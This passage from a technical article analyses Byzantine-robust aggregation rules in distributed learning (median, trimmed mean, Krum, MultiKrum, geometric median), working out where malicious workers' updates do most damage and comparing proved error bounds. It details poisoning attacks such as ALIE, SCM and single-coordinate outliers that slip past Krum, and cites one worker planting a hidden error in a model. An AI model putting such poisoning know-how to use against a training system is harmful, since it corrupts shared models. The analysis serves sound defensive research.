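which gives Φ(m) = 0.556 and m = 0.14. This is the maximum-bias formula in another form. A trimmed mean that removes 10% at each end deletes all the malicious values at the top and the lowest ninth of the honest values at the bottom. That ninth lies below a = −1.22. With φ for the normal density, the average of the remaining honest values is

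φ(a) / (1 − 1/9) = 0.189 / 0.889 = 0.21.

The trimmed mean can therefore move about 50% farther than the median. Huber showed in 1964 that this maximum movement, or maximum bias, is smallest for the median among all location estimates that shift along with their data, as Adrover and Ruiz (2025) recall in *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings*.

When the trimming matches the contamination, the trimmed mean's disadvantage relative to the median grows as attackers become rarer. At 1% contamination and 1% trimming, the median is displaced by 0.013 and the trimmed mean by 0.027, more than twice as far. This agrees with the theory in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (2025), where the best achievable bias for Gaussian data is proportional to the contamination rate and the trimmed mean does not achieve it.

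A server can reduce the damage by trimming more than it needs to. If it removes 20% at each end while attackers hold 10%, the maximum displacement falls from 0.21 to 0.16. But efficiency on clean normal data also drops, from 0.94 to 0.87, which is still well above the median's 0.64.

These displacements assume that the attackers hold a fixed 10% of the workers. If the attackers can see the honest values first and then take over the 10% of workers with the lowest values, the median moves by 0.25 and the trimmed mean by 0.35.

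### Where ALIE lands

When 10 of 100 workers are malicious, ALIE places their values at 0.11 standard deviations, which is on the median's ramp, just before the plateau begins at 0.14. The table gives the displacement for this and three other placements, in standard deviations of the honest workers' values. Contamination is 10% throughout, and the trimmed mean removes 10% of the values at each end.

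| Position of the outliers | Average | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 (ALIE) | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 1.22 (just inside the cut) | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| beyond all honest values | no limit | 0.14 | 0.21 |

ALIE falls 20% short of the median's maximum because it requires 51 workers at or beyond the attackers' value, while requiring 50 would bring that value to the edge of the plateau. One worker makes less difference in larger groups. With 100 attackers among 1,000 workers, the formula gives 0.137, which is 98% of the maximum. ALIE's value is therefore nearly the same as the smallest value that maximizes the median's sensitivity curve.

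The first preprint by Baruch and colleagues gives 0.23 for the same example. A malicious value that far out cannot itself become the median, but it lies on the plateau, where the median is an honest value at about 0.14, so the attack does more harm than it would at 0.11. Overshooting does not weaken the attack against the median unless the server also looks for suspicious values by other means.

Outliers at 0.11 standard deviations displace the trimmed mean by only about a fifteenth of the possible maximum, because outliers move it most when they lie in or beyond the tail of the honest values. They need not be extreme, since outliers at 2 standard deviations already achieve 96% of the maximum. Baruch and colleagues used 1 or 1.5 standard deviations in their experiments.

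They also tested a different rule under the name "trimmed mean", which keeps the n − 2f values nearest to the median, on either side. Contrary to their expectation, the two versions of the trimmed mean behave quite differently on the eleven-value sample. If the attackers send values just under 4, the median is 1 and the seven nearest values are −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 and both malicious ones, so the output is close to 1.86. Just above 4, the rule drops both malicious values and the output falls back to 1. This version has a sharp peak nearly twice as high as the plateau of the ordinary trimmed mean, so results for one do not apply to the other.

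### Does SCM defeat the trimmed mean?

Schroth and colleagues concluded from their 2023 simulations that SCM defeats every rule they considered, including the trimmed mean. The trimmed mean performed worst of all the rules under the attack designed for it, but the version they simulated could tolerate very few attackers.

Each pair of the 32 agents had a 70% chance of being connected, so an average neighbourhood held about 23 agents, including the one doing the aggregation. In a neighbourhood of that size, the trimming share of 0.0688 comes to 1.6 values at each end. The 2024 network had 30 agents and the same trimming share, so an average neighbourhood held about 21 agents and the share came to 1.5 values at each end. If the software rounded down, the rule deleted one value from each end in every neighbourhood of 15 to 29 agents, and two attackers were too many. If it rounded up, the rule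 deleted two from each end, and three attackers were too many. At a contamination rate of 10%, a neighbourhood of 22 agents has about two attackers.

Suppose the trimmed mean deletes one value per side and two of the 22 agents are attackers. If both attackers send 1,000, one of their values remains among the 20 averaged and shifts the output by about 50, compared with 91 for the plain average. A server that expected two attackers would delete two values per side, which would bound the effect of the same attack.

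Tuning the trimmed mean to an efficiency of 0.95 fixes its breakdown point without regard to the number of attackers. The trimmed share was also smaller than it needed to be. For large normal samples, trimming 6.88% gives an efficiency of 0.96, and an efficiency of 0.95 allows trimming about 9%. Trimming 10% is common in the statistical literature. *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (2025) cites Stephen Stigler's 1977 comparison on real datasets, in which the 10% trimmed mean was often among the very best estimators.

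When attackers outnumber the values trimmed from each side, the sensitivity curve has no peak, and an attacker strictly following SCM would send the largest number possible. The attack in these simulations instead followed the 2023 recipe, which keeps the malicious values just inside the cut, where the output stays within the range of the honest values. The trimmed mean's poor result may therefore come from small shifts repeated over many rounds, which could also happen with adequate trimming. But because the simulations trimmed too few values, they cannot establish that the trimmed mean fails when b is at least f.

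The 2024 preprint tests the median more cleanly by attacking it with very large values, which lie on its plateau and are therefore as harmful as any identical outliers can be in a single round. Honest agents formed a majority in every neighbourhood, so the median was inside its guaranteed range, but the training loss still diverged when the attackers kept pushing in a consistent direction. Baruch and colleagues report a comparable result for the nearest-to-median version of the trimmed mean. It discarded enough values for the number of attackers, yet accuracy on a standard image-recognition task dropped by 45% when a fifth of the workers were malicious.

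## Where the worst outliers lie for Krum and the geometric median

Krum and the geometric median measure distances between whole updates, so sorting each coordinate does not reveal their worst outliers. Krum outputs one of the updates it receives, and its sensitivity curve jumps whenever it selects a different one. The geometric median changes smoothly as the outlier moves, and its curve is nearly flat.

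### Krum on eleven values

Nine honest workers again send the integers from −4 to 4, and two attackers both send z. Krum scores each value using its seven nearest neighbours and outputs the value with the lowest score.

The sensitivity curve compares this output with Krum's output on the honest values alone, but here that reference is ambiguous. With seven neighbours, the honest values −1, 0 and 1 tie at a score of 44. If the server still allows for two attackers among the nine workers, it counts only five neighbours, and all the integers from −2 to 2 tie at 19. The displacements below are therefore distances from the honest average, 0. For positive z,

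output = z for z ≤ 2, 2 for 2 ≤ z < 5.5, 3 for 5.5 < z < 5.55, and −1, 0 or 1 beyond that.

The scores at three values of z explain the pattern. The last column gives the lowest score among −1, 0 and 1.

| z | Malicious values | Honest 2 | Honest 3 | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 19 | 33 | 21 |
| 5.52 | 114.46 | 43.78 | 43.70 | 44 |
| 6 | 139 | 51 | 49 | 44 |

At z = 2, the attackers share the lowest score with the honest worker who sent the same number. Beyond 2, Krum never selects a malicious value, but the malicious values still count as neighbours of the honest values 2 and 3, whose scores are

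s(2) = 19 + 2(z − 2)² and s(3) = 31 + 2(z − 3)².

As z grows, s(2) rises faster than s(3) because 2 is farther from the attackers. The two scores cross at z = 5.5, and Krum switches from 2 to 3. At z = 5.55, s(3) reaches 44, the score of the central values, which no longer have any malicious neighbours. Krum then selects a central value again.

The worst outliers therefore occupy an interval only 0.05 wide. An attacker who tries every whole number finds a displacement of 2 but misses the displacement of 3. Steps of 0.1 do no better, since 5.5 is an exact tie and 5.6 is too far. The halving search of Fang and colleagues cannot find the peak, because it stops only when Krum selects a malicious update. If it measured from 0 and began at 10, it would try 10, 5 and 2.5, then stop at 1.25.

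An attacker who knows the honest values can avoid the grid by solving for the ties between scores. Between ties, the output is either constant or equal to z, so the worst outlier must lie next to a tie. Aiming for the peak is still risky, because the output may drop from 3 to the centre if an honest value differs slightly from what the attacker expected. Any z from 2 to 5.5 reliably gives 2.

The peak also depends on how many neighbours the server counts. If it counts eight, as Bareilles and colleagues do, the largest displacement in this sample is 2, for z between 3.25 and 5.54, and the narrow spike at 3 disappears.

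### The steps of MultiKrum

Schroth and colleagues run MultiKrum with m = n − f = 9, so the server averages nine values and discards two. They describe the resulting curve as stepped, because individual updates enter or leave the average.

For z below 1.36, MultiKrum discards −4 and 4, and the output is 2z/9. At 1.36 the score of −3 overtakes that of 4. The server now discards −4 and −3 and keeps both malicious values, so

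output = (7 + 2z)/9 for z from 1.36 to 5.02.

This jump raises the output from 0.30 to 1.08, and it then climbs to 1.89 at z = 5.02. Just above that point, the server drops one malicious value and includes −3 again, which reduces the output to 1.00. The output rises to 1.11 at z = 6.02, where the server drops the other malicious value. From there on, the server keeps all nine honest values and the output is exactly 0.

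Near its peak, MultiKrum does worse than plain averaging, which gives only 0.91 at the same z. The average includes −4 and −3, which partly offset the attackers' values, while MultiKrum discards both.

*Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (Gillespie, 2026) gives the size of such a jump. If two updates a distance Δ apart change places at a score tie, the output moves by Δ/m, however small the change that broke the tie. At z = 5.02 the updates −3 and 5.02 change places, which moves the output by 8.02/9, or 0.89. Krum has m = 1 and jumps by the full Δ. Gillespie is concerned with several servers that each compute the same aggregate without a coordinator. Rounding differences in the last digit can lead them to select different updates, so Gillespie replaces floating-point arithmetic with exact integer arithmetic.

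Gillespie averages n − f − 2 updates, which is 7 in this sample. The peak hardly changes, at 1.88, but the server now discards four values. When z is between 4.16 and 8.30, it discards −4, −3 and both malicious values, and the output is 1. The outliers therefore do harm over a wider range, even though the server rejects them.

The table compares the rules on the same eleven values. In one dimension the geometric median is the ordinary median.

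| Rule | Largest displacement | Malicious values that cause it | Output for very distant outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | no limit | as large as possible | no limit |
| Median | 1 | 1 or more | 1 |
| Trimmed mean, b = 2 | 1 | 4 or more | 1 |
| Biweight | 1.47 | about 10.8 | 0 |
| MultiKrum, m = 9 | 1.89 | just below 5.02 | 0 |
| Talwar | 2.44 | about 13.4 | 0 |
| Krum | 3 | 5.5 to 5.55 | −1, 0 or 1 |

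In this sample, every rule that ignores very distant outliers has a higher peak than the median, which never ignores them.

### Krum in many dimensions

One-dimensional samples make Krum look safer than it is, because some honest values usually lie near the centre, where they get low scores. With many coordinates, no honest update lies near the centre. Suppose each coordinate of each honest update varies independently around a common mean with standard deviation σ. Small differences in d coordinates add up, so

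distance from an honest update to the honest average ≈ σ√d,

distance between two honest updates ≈ σ√(2d).

Suppose an outlier lies at distance D from the honest average. Its offset is nearly perpendicular to the honest workers' random deviations, so its distance from each honest update is about √(σ²d + D²). Honest updates are about σ√(2d) apart, so when D is less than σ√d, the outlier is closer to every honest update than they are to one another, and Krum selects it.

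For example, let d = 10,000 and σ = 1. Honest updates lie about 141 apart, but an outlier 90 away from their average is only about 135 from each of them. One attacker among a thousand workers is enough, because the comparison does not depend on the number of attackers.

Additional attackers widen the range. If all f of them send the same vector, each copy has f − 1 neighbours at distance zero and needs only n − 2f − 1 honest ones. An honest update has n − f − 2 honest neighbours when the outliers are farther away than the other honest updates. The outliers win if

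(n − 2f − 1)(σ²d + D²) < (n − f − 2) · 2σ²d,

which simplifies to

D² < σ²d · (n − 3)/(n − 2f − 1).

With one attacker, the fraction is 1 and the limit is σ√d. With 10 attackers among 100 workers, the limit is 1.11σ√d. At the smallest n that the original Krum allows, n = 2f + 3, the fraction equals f, so the limit grows to σ√(fd).

Without attackers, Krum outputs an honest update, which is already about σ√d from the honest average. A small group of attackers therefore adds little to the distance, but it gains control of the direction of the deviation. Honest deviations point in a different random direction each round and tend to cancel out, whereas an attacker can choose the same harmful direction every time.

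The height of the sensitivity curve does not reflect this advantage. If an added update makes Krum switch from one honest worker to another, the output moves by about σ√(2d). If Krum instead selects an outlier at D = σ√d, the output moves by √(σ²d + σ²d), the same distance. A search that maximizes distance from Krum's previous output would therefore score the harmless switch and the attack equally.

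MultiKrum dilutes the outliers by averaging. With 10 attackers among 100 workers and m = 90, all ten copies can enter the average, with a combined weight of one ninth. At the limit of 1.11σ√d, they move the output by about 0.12σ√d. This displacement still grows with √d but is much smaller than Krum's. Bareilles and colleagues proved that both rules have a finite worst-case error relative to the spread of the honest updates.

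### A single poisoned coordinate

*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) describes an attack that relies on the fact that Euclidean distance can be the same for small disagreements in every coordinate and a huge disagreement in just one. Honest updates disagree a little in every coordinate. An attacker can match the honest average in all coordinates but one, and deviate in that one by as much as an honest update's full distance from the average.

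Each malicious worker sends

honest average + γ · E,

where E is 1 in the chosen coordinate and 0 elsewhere. The attacker estimates the largest γ at which the rule still selects this vector. In the example with 10,000 dimensions, an outlier at distance 90 can therefore be 90 standard deviations from the average in one coordinate. A check of that coordinate alone would expose it immediately, but Krum checks only total distances.

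El Mhamdi and colleagues estimate that the largest γ grows as √d, with an extra factor of √f for Krum when n = 2f + 3. The Krum estimate agrees with the limit of σ√(fd) derived above. They attribute the factor of √f to the identical malicious updates, which lower one another's scores.

The attack was tested on Krum and on a rule called GeoMed, which is in fact the medoid, the submitted update with the smallest total distance to the others. Both rules must output one of the submitted updates. The true geometric median can lie between updates, so the results do not apply to it.

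On the MNIST handwritten digits, 30 honest and 27 malicious workers trained a network with about 80,000 parameters. The attack stopped after 50 rounds, but under both rules the model stayed useless for at least 950 more rounds. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the network had about a million parameters, and 18 of the 39 workers attacked throughout. Krum's accuracy had fallen by 33% after 1,000 rounds, and the medoid produced no useful model.

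Both tests used the largest number of attackers that Krum allows. El Mhamdi and colleagues also tried 9 attackers among 39 workers on MNIST. Krum and the medoid still failed with an initial learning rate of 1, but they withstood the attack when it was lowered to 0.2, although training was slower. The damage therefore depends on how far each update moves the model as well as on the room for poisoning.

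A single attacker can get past Krum repeatedly. In a separate experiment, reported in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), one of ten workers tried to plant a specific error in the model while keeping the model's overall accuracy high. Krum selected that worker's update in 26 of 40 rounds, compared with about four expected from random selection. The attacker planted the error, and the model still performed well overall.

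El Mhamdi and colleagues propose a defence called Bulyan, in which the server first runs Krum or a similar rule repeatedly to collect n − 2f updates. In each coordinate, it then averages the n − 4f collected values closest to their median, so an extreme value in one coordinate no longer reaches the aggregate. Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 workers, compared with 2f + 3 for Krum. In their tests with 9 attackers among 39 workers, it matched the accuracy of averaging only the honest updates.

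Bulyan limits the error in each coordinate to the order of σ. This blocks the attack on a single coordinate, but errors of that size in all d coordinates can still add up to a distance of order σ√d.

*SpectralKrum* (2025) reduces the number of dimensions instead. The server projects the updates onto a small learned subspace and runs Krum there. By the same calculation, an outlier in a k-dimensional subspace has about σ√k of room instead of σ√d. Krum cannot detect anything outside the subspace, so a second filter rejects updates with too much of their length outside it. Attackers who know the subspace can keep their updates close to it and pass this filter.

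### Equal pulls on the geometric median

The geometric median is the point where equal pulls from all the updates balance, and it need not be one of the submitted updates. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) describes this principle as "one voter, one vote with a unit force".

When there are no attackers and the honest distribution is symmetric, the data points' pulls on the geometric median balance at the distribution's centre. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) proves this for distributions whose contours are ellipsoids, provided the data do not all lie on one line. The geometric median of a large honest sample is therefore close to the honest average, unlike Krum's output.

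El-Mhamdi and colleagues also work out which outputs one participant can force, and the same reasoning covers f attackers. Except at points occupied by honest updates, the attackers can force the output to a point y exactly when the honest unit pulls at y sum to a vector of length at most f. The attackers' pulls can then cancel that vector.

The attackers can reach every such point with identical outliers. If the sum of the honest pulls has length exactly f, they place all their copies beyond y, in the direction opposite to that sum. If the sum is shorter, they place all their copies at y itself. SCM's restriction to identical updates therefore does not weaken the attack against the geometric median.

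A simple model gives the size of the largest displacement. Let the honest updates lie at distance R from their average, spread evenly over all directions, and let d be large. The attackers send updates far away in one direction, and the output moves a distance t that way. Almost all the honest deviations are nearly perpendicular to this direction, so each honest update is now √(R² + t²) from the output. The part of its unit pull that points back along the line of the attack is

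t / √(R² + t²).

The pulls of n − f honest workers must balance those of f attackers:

(n − f) · t / √(R² + t²) = f.

Writing ρ for f/(n − f), the ratio of attackers to honest workers, gives t / √(R² + t²) = ρ. Squaring both sides and solving for t yields

t = Rρ / √(1 − ρ²).

| Contamination rate | ρ | Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001R |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.11R |
| 40% | 0.67 | 0.89R |
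| 49% | 0.96 | 3.46R |

At half contamination, ρ equals 1 and the denominator is zero, so the displacement is unbounded. This is consistent with the breakdown point of one half.

*Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016) uses the same balance of forces for Gaussian data. It places all the outliers at one distant point, in a direction in which the honest data do not vary, and proves that the error grows at least in proportion to the contamination rate times √d. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) states the corresponding result for finite samples that vary equally in all directions. The √d enters the simple formula through R, which is about σ√d for independent coordinates.

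Attackers can move both the geometric median and Krum by a distance proportional to √d, but a few attackers can move Krum much further. A single attacker among 1,000 workers can move the geometric median by about 0.001σ√d, but can place Krum's output anywhere up to about σ√d from the honest average. At 10% contamination, the geometric median moves by 0.11σ√d, close to MultiKrum's 0.12σ√d.

### Why the plotted curve is almost flat

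Schroth and colleagues plot the height of the geometric median's sensitivity curve for outliers in two dimensions and describe it as "almost completely flat". In the model above, an outlier closer to the centre than t becomes the output. Once the outlier is farther away than t, the output stays at t, because an outlier's pull does not grow with distance. The curve therefore rises steeply over a short distance and then stays flat indefinitely.

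With 10 attackers among 100 workers, the plateau begins at 0.11R. Its height is the displacement times n, or about 11R. To cause the same displacement under plain averaging, the ten attackers would need to send updates about 1.1R from the honest average. The plateau means only that moving a distant outlier farther makes no difference. On a plot that extends several R in each direction, the dip in the middle is hard to see, and a viewer could misread the level surface as showing that outliers have no effect.

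The large-d formula understates the displacement in two dimensions. If the honest updates are spread evenly around a circle, many of them are nearly in line with the attack. Their pulls hardly change direction when the output moves, so they do little to limit how far it moves. A small share of attackers can move the output about 2Rρ, twice as far as in high dimensions.

For the same reason, the plateau's height depends on direction when the honest updates spread unevenly. If they lie mostly along one line, the output moves most easily along that line. El-Mhamdi and colleagues found that a strategic participant does best to report a vector closer to the directions in which the others vary most. Their participant wants the output near a chosen target, while SCM moves it as far as possible, but both take advantage of how easily the output moves in these directions. An attacker who uses SCM against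 the geometric median therefore has to search over directions, but can place the outlier at almost any distance.

### Curves without training runs

The 2024 preprint by Schroth and colleagues plots sensitivity curves for MultiKrum and the geometric median, but its training results for both rules come only from runs without attackers. In those runs, MultiKrum reaches about 98% accuracy on MNIST and the geometric median about 96%. The preprint tests its SCM attack in training on Iterative Outlier Scissor (IOS) and the Huber M-estimator. It also tests a large-value attack on the median and several other attacks on a clipping rule.

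IOS and MultiKrum both discard f updates and average the rest, so the results for IOS are some indirect evidence about MultiKrum. On the eleven values, IOS also produces (7 + 2z)/9 near its peak. It keeps both malicious values up to a slightly larger z than MultiKrum does, 6.29, and reaches a displacement of 2.17, compared with 1.89 for MultiKrum. In the training runs, SCM did more damage to IOS than either ALIE or very large values did, and it would probably affect MultiKrum similarly.

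The closest comparison for the geometric median is the attack on the coordinate-wise median, which also has a plateau. A direct test would be easy, because very large updates in a fixed direction already lie on the geometric median's plateau.

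## The case for judging aggregators by guaranteed error bounds

Even a carefully optimized attack gives only a lower bound on the damage a rule allows, so a rule that looks robust under one attack may fail under another. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) trained a network on the MNIST digits with 17 workers, 4 of them malicious, and tested each rule against five attacks. With Krum, the network reached 87% accuracy under one attack but 10%, no better than random guessing, under another. With the geometric median, it reached 92% under an optimized version of ALIE but only 58% when the attackers reversed the signs of their updates.

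The ByzFL library, by González and colleagues, runs every attack on the user's list and reports the aggregation rule's lowest accuracy. That result depends on which attacks are listed, whereas a proved error bound covers every attack, including those nobody has thought of yet.

### The robustness coefficient

Let S be any set of n − f of the n updates. Write x̄ for its average and V for its variance, the average squared distance of its members from x̄. Allouah and colleagues call a rule F (f, κ)-robust if

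‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · V

for all possible updates and every choice of S. The server does not know which n − f updates are honest, so the inequality must hold for every set that might be. When S is the honest set, V is the honest variance.

A rule that satisfies the inequality with κ = 5 also satisfies it with κ = 6, so κ alone does not describe a rule uniquely. In February 2026, Bareilles and colleagues therefore defined the robustness coefficient as the smallest value that works:

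κ* = the largest ‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² / V over all updates and all S.

Any example, and so any attack, gives a lower bound on κ*. An upper bound needs a proof that covers all inputs at once.

The squares in the definition matter for coordinate-wise rules because squared errors and variances both add up over coordinates. A κ that holds for single numbers therefore also holds for vectors of any dimension d, although V usually grows with d. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) uses unsquared distances, and its bound for the coordinate-wise median has an extra factor of √d.

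### Two clusters and a limit for every rule

Suppose 90 of 100 workers send 0, the other 10 send 1, and the server allows for 10 attackers. If those 10 are the attackers, the honest values have zero variance, so any rule with a finite κ must return exactly 0.

But the ten 1s may be honest, with the attackers hiding among the 0s. The honest updates are then eighty 0s and ten 1s, with an average of 1/9 and a variance of 8/81. The server has received the same 100 numbers as before, so it returns 0 again, and the ratio is

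(1/9)² / (8/81) = 1/8 = 0.125.

For general n and f, the honest average is f/(n − f) and the variance is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². Dividing the squared average by the variance gives

κ* ≥ f / (n − 2f).

Allouah and colleagues prove that this limit holds for every aggregation rule. In the example, the attackers send the most common value and do harm by making an honest minority look malicious.

### From one round to the end of training

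Allouah and colleagues also turn κ into a limit on the final training error. Suppose the honest variance of the gradients never exceeds G², and the gradient of the honest workers' average loss changes by at most L times the distance the model moves. Let the server use a step size of 1/L. Each round then satisfies

loss after ≤ loss before − (‖gradient‖² − ‖error‖²) / (2L),

where the error is the difference between the server's aggregate and the honest average gradient. By the definition of κ, the squared error is at most κG². The loss therefore keeps falling as long as the squared gradient is larger than that.

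After T rounds, the server keeps the model at which the aggregate was smallest. The squared gradient there is at most

4κG² + 4L · (initial loss − lowest possible loss) / T.

As training goes on, the second term vanishes and leaves only the first, which is half of G² at κ = 0.125. The theorem holds even if the attackers change their strategy every round, because the error is limited in each round. It applies to workers that compute exact gradients over all their data. For workers that use random samples of their data, Allouah and colleagues prove a similar limit in expectation when training uses momentum.

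A small gradient does not always mean an accurate model, since a neural network can stall at a poor solution. The theorem is also uninformative if the squared gradient is already below 4κG² when training starts.

Some error is unavoidable. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) constructs two training problems with different solutions and a robust rule that returns the same aggregate for both, so any training method that relies on this rule must get at least one of them wrong.

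### Coefficients for a hundred workers

With n = 100 and f = 10, Bareilles and colleagues place Krum's κ* between 1.20 and 6.56. Allouah and colleagues had earlier given an upper bound of 6.75. The lower bound of 1.20 comes from an example in which 49 honest workers send 1, while the other 41 honest workers and all ten attackers send 0. Krum returns 0 because the 0s are the majority, but the honest average is 0.54.

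For MultiKrum with m = 90, the lower bound is 0.5 and the upper bound is 2.62. In the example behind the lower bound, ten honest workers send −1, eighty send 0, and the attackers send slightly less than 1. The attackers' values are slightly closer to 0 than the −1s are, so MultiKrum discards the −1s and keeps the malicious values. Its output is about 1/9, while the honest average is −1/9. The gap between them is twice that in the two-cluster example and the honest variance is the same, so the ratio is four times as large.

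In this case, the upper bound for MultiKrum is the same as Krum's when m, the number of updates the server averages, is below 39. From m = 39 onwards, the bound improves as m increases.

Bareilles and colleagues left the exact coefficients of the trimmed mean, the median and the geometric median as an open problem, but elementary arguments give the exact values. Allouah and colleagues had given upper bounds of 0.84 for the trimmed mean and 5.06 for each of the other two. In November 2026, *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* still followed their proof for the trimmed mean, which gives the right order of magnitude.

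Take one coordinate, and suppose that some a of the N honest values average D above the honest mean. The other N − a values must then average aD/(N − a) below it. The variance is smallest when each group is bunched at a single point, and there it equals D² · a/(N − a). Therefore

D² / V ≤ (N − a) / a.

The trimmed mean that deletes ten values per side moves farthest when all attackers send huge values. Its output is then the average of the 80 highest honest values, so a = 80, N = 90 and the ratio is at most 10/80 = 0.125. This ratio equals the limit for every rule, so no rule has a smaller worst case.

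Ten huge values push the median up to the midpoint between the 50th and 51st honest values. That midpoint cannot exceed the average of the 41 honest values from the 50th upwards, so the ratio is at most 49/41, about 1.20. The Krum example reaches this bound because the median of its updates is also 0.

For the geometric median, put the output at the origin and let D be the distance from there to the honest average. All n updates pull on the output with at most unit force, and the pulls balance. Along the line towards the honest average, the forward pulls therefore add up to at most n/2. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

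(n − f) · D² ≤ (n/2) · (V + D²),

and hence D²/V ≤ n/(n − 2f) = 1.25. In two or more dimensions, attackers can come as close to this value as they like if 50 honest updates lie in one tight group and 40 in another. All ten attackers join the smaller group.

The table also gives the ratio for Gaussian honest updates when the attackers choose the worst outliers. These ratios are calculated from the displacements in the two previous sections, and those for Krum, MultiKrum and the geometric median assume many dimensions.

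| Rule | Upper bound of Allouah and colleagues | κ* | Ratio for Gaussian updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean, b = 10 | 0.84 | 0.125 | 0.045 |
| MultiKrum, m = 90 | none | 0.5 to 2.62 | 0.015 |
| Median | 5.06 | 1.20 | 0.02 |
| Geometric median | 5.06 | 1.25 | 0.0125 |
| Krum | 6.75 | 1.20 to 6.56 | 1.23 |

### Searching for the worst honest sample

SCM searches for the worst outliers for a fixed set of honest updates, while the search behind κ* also varies the honest updates. In the sample of eleven values, where nine honest workers send the integers from −4 to 4, two attackers can move the median by 1. The ratio of the squared error to the honest variance of 6.7 is then 0.15. If five honest workers instead send 1 and four send 0, the attackers can make the median 0 by both sending 0. The honest average is 5/9, so the ratio is 1.25, more than eight times as high. SCM would find this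 attack only if it were given those nine honest values.

For every rule in the table except Krum, the Gaussian ratio is below 0.125, the lowest ratio that any rule can guarantee. The worst honest sample therefore matters more than the worst outlier. Replacing Gaussian honest updates with the worst possible ones raises the trimmed mean's ratio almost threefold, the median's about sixtyfold and the geometric median's a hundredfold.

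The gap widens as attackers become rarer. The smallest achievable bias is proportional to the contamination rate for Gaussian data, but to the square root of that rate for data assumed only to have finite variance, according to *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*. At a contamination rate of 1%, squaring the bias gives ratios on the order of 0.0001 for Gaussian data and 0.01 for finite-variance data.

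Among the trimmed mean, the median and the geometric median, the trimmed mean ranks best by κ* but worst on Gaussian data. It limits the damage when honest updates form two unequal groups, whereas one group can almost entirely determine the output of the other two aggregators. A defender who expects roughly symmetric updates has good reason to prefer the median despite its larger coefficient.

Ten attackers can achieve a ratio of about 1.23 against Krum in many dimensions, even when the honest updates are ordinary Gaussian samples. This is slightly above the published lower bound on Krum's κ*.

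Iverson and colleagues' bound on how far the median can move is a compromise, since it covers every attack but only typical Gaussian samples. Such a bound is much closer to the Gaussian column than to κ*, but a server can rely on it only if the honest updates are Gaussian.

### Workers with different data

In practice, honest updates can be far from Gaussian, especially when workers hold different data. A hospital that treats mostly children may send gradients unlike those of any other hospital, and a server can easily misclassify it as an attacker. More data per worker reduces random noise in the gradients but does not remove differences caused by workers holding different kinds of data.

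The assumption that honest variance never exceeds a fixed G² is also too restrictive, as Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, point out. It fails even for simple least-squares regression. They allow the honest variance of the gradients to be as large as

G² + B² · ‖average honest gradient‖²,

so that workers may disagree more when the model is far from a solution. The error that remains after long training is then of the order of

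κG² / (1 − κB²),

and their matching lower bounds show that the analysis cannot improve on this order. The theorem requires κB² to be less than 1. A rule with κ = 0.125 can therefore tolerate B² up to nearly 8, while one with κ = 1.2 needs B² below 0.83. A larger coefficient raises the remaining error and can also remove the guarantee altogether.

Allouah and colleagues propose a remedy called nearest-neighbour mixing. Before aggregating, the server replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours, counting the update itself. In the example of 49 ones and 51 zeros, each 1 becomes the average of 49 ones and 41 zeros, about 0.54. Each 0 becomes the average of 51 zeros and 39 ones, about 0.43. The median rises from 0 to 0.43, closer to the original honest average of 0.54, and the ratio falls from 1.20 to 0.05.

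They prove that if a rule is (f, κ)-robust, mixing first makes it (f, κ′)-robust with

κ′ ≤ 8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1).

With mixing, the guaranteed coefficient shrinks in proportion to f/n when attackers are rare, whereas the median's coefficient without mixing stays near 1 even with a single attacker. For the geometric median with one attacker among 100 workers, mixing lowers the coefficient from 1.02 to 0.16. With ten attackers, the formula gives 2.0 with mixing, which is worse than the 1.25 without it, so the proof does not explain any benefit from mixing at a contamination rate of 10%.

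In training, mixing helped even when attackers were common. Allouah and colleagues ran an MNIST test with 4 malicious workers among 17 and divided the digits very unevenly between the workers. The table gives each rule's lowest accuracy across the five attacks. Without attackers, ordinary averaging reached 98%.

| Rule | Without mixing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 70% |
| Median | 19% | 75% |
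| Trimmed mean | 27% | 79% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 75% |

An older remedy, bucketing, puts the updates into random groups and passes the group averages to the aggregation rule. The lowest accuracies with bucketing were between 36% and 43%. Mixing was not better in every case, since it reduced the geometric median's accuracy under ALIE from 92% to 81%.

### Robustness when nobody attacks

Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, proved that the more attackers an aggregation rule can tolerate, the larger its worst-case error when there are none. A trimmed mean that deletes b values per side has a worst-case error ratio of b/(n − b) when all workers are honest. For n = 100, this is 0.11 with b = 10 and 0.67 with b = 40. The median's ratio is 0.96 and the geometric median's is 1, while plain averaging has no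 error.

Ten attackers raise these ratios only a little, from 0.11 to 0.125 for the trimmed mean, from 0.96 to 1.20 for the median and from 1 to 1.25 for the geometric median. Most of κ* therefore reflects how badly a rule can misrepresent lopsided honest updates. This error matters to a defender because it harms the model whatever its cause, but κ* is a poor measure of what the attackers add. The sensitivity curve measures that better, because it compares the rule's output under attack with its output on the honest updates alone.

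The server seldom knows how many attackers there are. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, study a server that prepares for b attackers when there are actually f. If b is at least f, they prove that every rule prepared for b attackers has a worst-case ratio of at least

b / (n − f − b).

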